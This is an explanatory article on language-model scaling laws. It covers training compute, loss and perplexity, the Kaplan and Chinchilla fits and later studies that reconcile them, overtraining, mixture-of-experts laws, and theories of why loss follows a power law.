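# AI scaling laws: what they predict, why laboratories rely on them, and what they leave out

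## How a language model is trained and scored

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how the errors in those probabilities shrink as developers give a model more adjustable numbers (parameters), more text to learn from and more computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found smooth trends of this kind, some across more than seven orders of magnitude, and the leading AI laboratories have since built their strategy on them. This raises the questions of how far more data, computing power and parameters improve a model, and whether that kind of improvement covers what people want from AI.

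Both questions depend on one measurement, the loss, which laboratories rarely published for their best models until late 2026. That year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-leader of the 2020 study, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

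### Tokens, parameters and training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens first. The tokenizer that Kaplan and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and turned 16.2 billion words from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

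Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model. They start out as random values, and most are in large tables that the model multiplies its input by. Training adjusts them by repeating one step a great many times, as *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes. The model takes a stretch of real text and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could follow. The training program computes the loss by comparing these probabilities with the tokens that did follow. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter affected the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

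Training data (D) is the number of tokens a model trains on, and training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training takes. For an ordinary model the three quantities obey a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of six. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. At each layer, the backward pass calculates how the layer's parameters affect the loss, in order to adjust them, and how its inputs affect the loss, in order to continue the calculation in the layer below. Each of these calculations takes as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the same two-to-one ratio of backward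 to forward operations for most layers when training runs in large batches. The ratio for the first layer is one to one because there is no layer below it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully documents the training of a 32-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI. The model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, which by the formula took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. At that speed, 1,024 chips would finish in 32 days without interruptions. The actual run took nine and a half days on 512 chips and another 35 on 1,024, including crashes.

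The approximation omits attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention requires more computation as the text gets longer. In a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, it takes more computation than the rest of the network once the text exceeds about 64,000 tokens. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative blocks. For these models, N must count only the parameters that each token activates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the full 1.6 trillion would overstate the figure more than thirtyfold.

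D in the formula counts a token each time the model processes it, including repeats. In the standard training run of Kaplan and colleagues, a model processed about 131 billion tokens from a collection of 23 billion, so it went through each passage around six times.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Repeating this for every other token and averaging the results gives the overall loss.

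Suppose a model gave the correct next token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 at three successive positions.

| Position | Probability of the correct token | Negative natural logarithm | Negative logarithm to base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.32 |
| Average | | 1.461 | 2.11 |

The loss is 1.461. Its exponential, e^1.461 ≈ 4.31, is the perplexity, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.31 equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

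Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes add heavily to the total. If the model gave the correct token a one-in-a-thousand chance, that token adds 6.9, about as much as ten correct tokens that it gave an even chance. Researchers compute the figure on text that they held back from training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens.

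Loss scores a model's whole probability distribution over possible next tokens rather than a single chosen answer. For example, real texts might continue a certain phrase with "tea" six times in ten and with "coffee" the other four. If one model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01, a user who takes only the most likely word always gets "tea" from both. But the first model has a loss of 0.67 and the second a loss of 1.85, because the second gives a probability of only 0.01 to the word that follows in four texts out of ten. No model could get below 0.67 in this example, because the texts themselves vary, and this minimum is called the irreducible loss. Loss is also averaged with equal weight on every token, so a comma counts as much as a digit on which a calculation depends.

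### Why prediction is compression

A program that predicts text well can also compress it into little space, and the relationship between prediction and compression is exact. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces this idea to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951. The standard technique is arithmetic coding, which *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes step by step. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next token, with widths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. The sender keeps the slice for the actual token, divides it in the same way for the following token, and so on.

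The three tokens above narrow the slice to 0.5, then to 0.125, and then to 0.0125, or one eightieth. A number inside that last slice stands for the whole passage, because a receiver with the same model can compute the same slices and recover the tokens in order. Specifying a slice that narrow takes about 6.3 binary digits, or bits, the sum of the last column in the table. (Real codes need slightly more, but Greene puts the excess at a couple of bits even for long sequences.) Listing the three tokens by their numbers in a 50,257-token vocabulary would take 47 bits.

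High probabilities for the right tokens make wide slices, which take few bits to identify. Training that lowers the loss on a text therefore shortens the compressed version by the same proportion, which is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) treats the usual training objective as maximum compression. The comparison favors language models in one respect, because the compressed file excludes the model, which the receiver must already have and which may be far larger than the text.

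Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text. If a second model used a tokenizer that cut the same passage into four tokens, and gave the whole passage the same one-in-eighty probability, the loss would fall from 1.46 to 1.10 even though the prediction was no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this problem with comparisons between laboratories. Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes needed to store the text gives a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. If the passage occupies 15 bytes, both models score 0.42 bits per byte. Ettinger and colleagues use this measure to judge small trial models, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses it to compare three of DeepSeek's models. The models must still be scored on the same text, since some kinds of writing are more predictable than others.

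### Power laws

A power law ties two quantities together through a fixed exponent. For loss L and training compute C it has the form

L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants. Multiplying the compute by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor, wherever one starts. The figures below come from an invented law with a = 4 and b = 0.1, and they count compute in multiples of the smallest run.

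| Compute | Logarithm of compute (base 10) | Loss | Logarithm of loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.18 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.52 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.59 | 0.20 |

Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.79. In absolute terms the gains dwindle, from 0.82 at the first increase to 0.41 at the fourth. The logarithms behave more simply: whenever one column rises by 1, the other falls by 0.1. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula shows why:

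log L = log a − b × log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −b, so a power law appears as a straight line on a chart whose axes both increase by factors of ten. Developers can fit the line to small training runs and extend it to estimate the result of a larger one.

Such a chart can mislead, because equal distances along the horizontal axis represent larger and larger sums of money. Under the invented law, halving the loss takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much compute. Measured slopes are also shallow. In the 2020 fits, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by 5%.

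### The two stages of training, and what happens in use

The training described so far is pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on web pages. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what lets the model access it.

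The Olmo 3 team published its data and code for both stages. It trained its 32-billion-parameter base model first on the 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on another 100 billion that included many long documents. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the text of good example answers. The team then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning (RL).

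In RL, the model writes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example text. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In mathematics, the score may depend only on whether the final result is correct. DeepSeek used fine-tuning and RL to make separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' probabilities.

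Pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days that the Olmo team needed for its first reasoning model, but the later stages changed the result a great deal. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 43.8%. The post-trained Olmo 3.1 Think, which received a further 21 days of RL and writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 96.2%. The test conditions differed, so the gap is only a rough guide to what post-training added. Pretraining loss cannot reflect any of that gain because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the RL stage. Mowshowitz concludes that the measure misses at least half the picture.

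Inference is the use of a finished model, whose parameters no longer change. Given a user's prompt, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one, drawn in proportion to the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. With random draws, the same prompt can produce different answers.

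Inference has no backward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations, a third as many as in training. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro that is roughly 10¹¹ operations. Total inference compute therefore equals pretraining compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, or about 99 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The compute used for one answer also varies with the number of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three modes, ranging from an immediate reply to very long reasoning, and a user who chooses a longer one uses more compute on the question without any further training.

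## The scaling laws for parameters, data and compute

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured power laws in machine learning before laboratories were planning large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They roughly doubled the portion of each training set they used at each step and looked for the best model size for that amount of data. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35.

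Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but with real data the error fell far more slowly as the amount of data grew. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5 and about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07. Better model designs lowered the error at every data size but left the exponent unchanged.

### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues studied only language models and covered a much wider range of sizes. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They did not count embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers for the model to process. The trends were cleaner without them. They fitted separate laws for parameters, data and compute, each in conditions where the other two did not limit performance.

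| Quantity | Conditions | Law | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | Ample data, training continued to convergence | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss falls 16% |
| Data (D) | Large model, training stopped once the loss on held-back text stopped falling | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss falls 20% |
| Compute (C) | Ample data, best model size for each budget | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss falls 11% |

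The compute law uses petaflop-days as its unit, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. None of the three laws includes an irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the curves must flatten before they reach zero, but saw no sign of flattening in the range they studied.

A model's size affected its loss far more than its shape did. At a fixed number of parameters, the ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones.

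A joint formula covers cases where both parameters and data are limited:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

The team fitted this formula separately and got slightly different constants: α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. With these values, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a predicted loss of 2.31 after training on 22 billion tokens, compared with 2.25 with unlimited data. A model ten times larger would reach 2.09 on the same 22 billion tokens and 1.89 with unlimited data, so the shortage of text raises the larger model's loss by about three times as much. To keep that penalty constant, the formula requires about five times as much data for every eightfold increase in parameters.

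That rule concerns models trained for as long as training helps. A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and a longer run. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so the best use of a budget was to train a very large model and stop well before convergence. In their fits, the optimal number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the optimal model would have about 5.4 times the parameters but train on only 1.9 times the data.

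Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on only 270 billion.

### Chinchilla

A team at DeepMind then found that these models were too large for their training compute (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). The team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and data.

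One method used whole training curves. The team trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout each run. They then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

In another method, the team trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Within a budget, a very small model lacks capacity and a very large one is trained on too little text, so loss plotted against size forms a U-shaped curve. The team fitted a parabola to each curve to find the size with the lowest loss. With this method, they found that the best size grew as C^0.49.

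The remaining method fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The five constants are found by numerical search. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out the standard procedure, which runs the search from each point on a grid of 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result. This fit gave an exponent of 0.46.

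All three estimates are close to one half and far from 0.73. An exponent of one half means that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so a laboratory with four times the compute should train a model twice as large on twice as much text. The training-curve estimate implies that a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as were used for GPT-3.

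### Deriving the compute-optimal split

The best split follows from the formula with some calculus. The budget fixes C = 6ND, so choosing N also sets D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves one unknown:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the parameter term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

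Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Each side is the amount by which the loss falls for a small proportional increase in one quantity. At the optimum, then, 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more data. If one side were larger, the developer could lower the loss by shifting compute toward it. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

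D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every budget. If β is larger, the best model size grows faster than the data. Along this optimal path the reducible loss, L − E, falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α+β).

### Gopher and Chinchilla in numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, and its training run used more than four times as much data. The team counted the two runs as using equal compute.

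The constants they published for the formula are unsuitable for this comparison. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colors of the points in a published chart. With the published constants, the formula fitted these points badly and implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which agreed with the other two methods.

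This had two causes. The paper had rounded its constants, and rounding an exponent matters when the formula applies it to numbers in the billions. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because the original team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. Stopping early also made the reported uncertainty far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs. A lead Chinchilla author confirmed the fault.

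The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It gives these results for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.04 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ |
| Irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from finite parameters | 0.050 | 0.081 |
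| Loss from finite data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher's limited size adds little to its loss, but its shortage of training text adds a great deal. For Chinchilla, the parameter and data terms are nearly equal, as they should be at the optimum when α and β are close. For Chinchilla's compute, the derived equations give an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, almost exactly what the team used.

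By the 6ND approximation, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher. A model with exactly Gopher's compute and the best split between parameters and data would have a predicted loss of 1.978, so the split explains more than four-fifths of the gap in predicted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and the extra compute explains the rest. The gap is numerically small, but an optimally split run could match Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute under the same formula.

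Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on nearly every test, with a quarter of the compute per token when in use. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. The team had also switched to a better training algorithm and changed the tokenizer slightly, which may explain part of the improvement, and they had only these two runs at large scale.

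The compute exponents in the 2020 and 2022 results, 0.050 and about 0.178, describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues applied theirs to the whole loss, while the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the part above the irreducible loss, E. Under the corrected formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute would cut the reducible loss by a third, but the total would fall only from 1.97 to 1.92. Under the 2020 law, the total would fall by 11%. Forecasts for bigger models therefore depend heavily on whether the law includes an irreducible loss.

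### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the learning rate schedule in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had distorted the estimated split. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, so that the last steps make fine adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this decline over about 130 billion tokens for every model. A loss measured earlier in such a run is higher than the final loss of a run designed to end at that point, so short training looks worse than it should. Two later studies tested this explanation and found that other causes mattered more.

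Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the missing embedding parameters. The embedding table is a negligible part of a large model but can hold most of the parameters in a small one. They estimate that it holds half of all parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million. Since most of the 2020 models were small, leaving out the table changed both their apparent size and their apparent compute, with the largest effect on the smallest models.

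To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters. When they left out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues had in 2020, the optimal size seemed to grow as C^0.78 with the formula's corrected constants and C^0.74 with its original ones, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020. Pearce and Song confirmed this by training five real models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

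In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 set-up and corrected it one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each step, on two collections of web text.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
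|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Instead keep the learning rate constant after warmup, and tune it and the batch size for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues reached that figure by correcting a raw exponent of 0.88 for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters.

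The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Like the embedding table, it grows with the vocabulary, so it takes up a large share of a small model. Omitting it understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size. Small models should have finished training before then, but had to continue with a poorly set learning rate. They therefore seemed to need more data than they did, which made the need for data appear to grow slowly with compute. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem because it gave small models only a few hundred parameter updates in an optimal run.

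Both studies reject the original explanation. Matching the decline to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03 in Porian and colleagues' experiments. In Pearce and Song's, it moved by the same amount in the wrong direction. The parameter count explains nearly the whole gap in Pearce and Song's simulation but less than half of it in Porian and colleagues' runs. The results may differ because the simulation extends to far smaller models, where embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters. Both studies find that, with these errors corrected, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

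The exact ratio is less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was compatible with ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. They also cite work by DeepSeek in which better training text lowered the best ratio. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the parabola method. In its own fit to 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs, the best model size grows as C^0.57, so the estimate still depends on the choice of runs and method.

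### Training past the compute-optimal point

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often exceed this ratio on purpose because they must also pay to run the model after training. That cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a smaller model saves money every time someone uses it.

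The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of this trade. The table compares Chinchilla with two smaller models that have the same predicted loss of 1.97.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ |
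| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Halving Chinchilla's size while keeping its loss the same raises the training compute by 30% and halves the compute needed to process each token in use. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed more than about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. Halving the size again brings the training compute to more than five times Chinchilla's. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss, because the loss from finite parameters alone would exceed Chinchilla's reducible loss.

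Actual models follow this pattern. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) calculates that OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 17.5 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio implies. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the ratio. Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens of general text per parameter. Researchers call such models overtrained because their training continued past the compute-optimal point, although their loss was still falling.

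The case for small models becomes stronger when users want many attempts at each problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula and fixed the compute available for answering. With that compute fixed, a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts for every one by a 70-billion-parameter model. They fitted their formulas to 106 saved models and found that the best model was much smaller, and trained for much longer, than under the Chinchilla split. New models they trained this way beat models trained with the Chinchilla split when both had the same compute for answering. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although the overtrained models were harder to fine-tune. All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so it is uncertain how large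 the shift would be for leading models.

### Newer fits

The Chinchilla formula is less accurate for overtrained models. It adds a term for parameters to a term for data, which implies that a given increase in data lowers the loss equally for small and large models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Skaling* (2026), using 404 published training runs, known as the Farseer data, and 134 of their own. They found that larger models gained more from extra data. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the range but erred by up to several percent where parameters and data were most unbalanced.

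Errors of that size are larger than the 1.3% gap between the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla, so the calculations above for heavily overtrained models are rough guides.

Videau and colleagues proposed a formula with one more constant, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With any other value, the benefit of data depends on model size, as in the joint formula of 2020. On the two main sets of runs, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45. When the team used its smaller runs to predict three much larger ones, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the original Chinchilla results, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula did about as well as the old one.

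The extra constant also changes the recommended split between parameters and data. For compute budgets ten times beyond the Farseer data, the old and new formulas give numbers of tokens per parameter that differ about tenfold. The best ratio falls as compute grows in the Farseer data but rises in Meta's runs, so a developer cannot safely reuse a ratio found with a different model and training text.

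Estimates of the irreducible loss are even less reliable. On the Farseer data, E is 0.45 in the additive formula and 0.03 in the new one, although both fit the runs closely. None of the runs came near enough to a floor to show where it is, and a slowly falling term can look like a constant. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is nearly zero. Likewise, the value of 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla formula helps the formula fit but does not measure how unpredictable language is.

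Developers can avoid some of these problems by fixing the ratio of tokens to parameters and fitting a curve that predicts loss from compute alone. Videau and colleagues describe this as the usual practice at leading laboratories. In their test, such curves had an average error of 1.0% in predicting the losses of the Farseer runs that used the most compute, compared with 0.6% for the new formula and 2.3% for the additive one. Near the best ratio, the simple curves were the most accurate by a small margin, but developers can't use them to choose that ratio.

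*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets both α and β to one third, for theoretical reasons. The optimal model size then grows as C^(1/2) and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). The paper finds good agreement with both the Chinchilla and the Farseer data. But when Videau and colleagues fitted the additive formula to the Farseer runs without fixing the exponents, they got 0.27 and 0.24, so data of this kind evidently fit more than one set of constants.

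All of these formulas treat each token as new. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out that the classical laws assume an unlimited supply of fresh text, and repeated text needs a separate correction.

### Models that use part of their parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the model's blocks, called experts, so the model has both an active and a total parameter count. Only the active parameters count toward training compute, but the inactive ones store information that other tokens can use. The Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters therefore has no clear meaning for such a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter but 21 per total parameter, so it looks heavily overtrained by the active count and compute-optimal by the total count.

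Researchers have therefore added variables to the laws. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reviews versions from 2024 and 2025 that include the number of experts, the size of each expert and the share of experts that each token activates. Its own analysis supports increasing data and active parameters together, as in ordinary models. Adding experts mainly lowers the loss curve without making it steeper.

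One such law describes what happens when the total size stays fixed. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), the loss is proportional to

N_total^(−0.052) × s^0.018 × n^0.005

where n is the number of experts and s is the sparsity, which falls as each token activates more of them. Total parameters have the strongest effect: ten times as many lower the loss by 11%. At a given total, activating more experts also helps, but every token then takes more compute.

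Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, held compute fixed instead. Working at Amazon, they trained models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters, and fitted a law in four variables: total parameters, the share of parameters that are inactive, how finely the experts are divided, and the number of tokens. At every compute budget, the predicted loss kept falling as the inactive share rose to 98.5%, the highest in their data, so a law that counts only operations gives no reason to stop adding inactive parameters.

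The limit comes from the hardware, because inactive parameters still take up memory and the chips must pass tokens to and from whichever chip holds the right expert. As a model becomes sparser, the chips spend more of their time on this traffic and complete fewer useful operations per hour. Sarkar and colleagues built a model of these delays and combined it with their scaling law. The sparsest design needed more operations than a cluster of four machines could deliver in five days. A less sparse model had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest design could reach in that time, a larger gain than the corrected formula gives Chinchilla over Gopher. In test runs with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of the designs did reverse when the team compared them by hardware time instead of operations.

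## Why loss follows a power law and what changes its slope

The formulas in the last section describe how loss falls but don't explain why, which matters to developers because the cause determines what they can change. Better text could make the curve steeper if the exponent comes from the statistics of text, but can only lower the curve without changing its slope if the exponent comes from the way networks learn. Researchers have proposed explanations of both kinds, and the evidence from 2026 is not enough to decide between them.

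### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treat a model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills and facts. Continuing a sequence of numbers is one example. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most often needed skills first. The theory assumes that the share of tokens that require the kth most common skill follows a power law, much as the frequencies of words do:

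p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose that a token adds b to the loss if the model lacks the relevant skill, and a smaller amount a if the model has it. A model with the n most common skills then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve beyond n, which is proportional to n^(−α), so the loss above the floor a also falls as n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).

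The argument for data is similar. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, a model trained on D tokens of text learns every skill that appears at least that many times. The number of skills learned then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

This implies that the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, but published fits disagree. It was smaller in the original Chinchilla fit, at 0.28 against 0.34, but larger in the 2020 laws and the corrected Chinchilla formula. For the corrected parameter exponent of 0.348, the predicted data exponent is 0.258, while the fitted value is 0.366.

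Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. The average over all of them fell smoothly, so a smooth loss curve can be made up of many abrupt gains.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also reports a rougher test on real language models, the open Pythia family. Their loss fell as a power of parameter count with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.083. To estimate the actual slope, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that affected its parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

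Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) refitted the same Pythia losses with an irreducible loss included, and the exponent nearly doubled. The estimated slope is compatible with either exponent, so the test is weak. Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually as models grew, which the theory can explain only if most predictions draw on many skills. Michaud and colleagues considered the assumption of separate skills their riskiest.

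### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry instead. Texts vary in many ways, but perhaps only d independent quantities matter for predicting the next token. A trained network would then represent each text as a point in a d-dimensional space, divide that space into small regions, and use a simple approximation in each.

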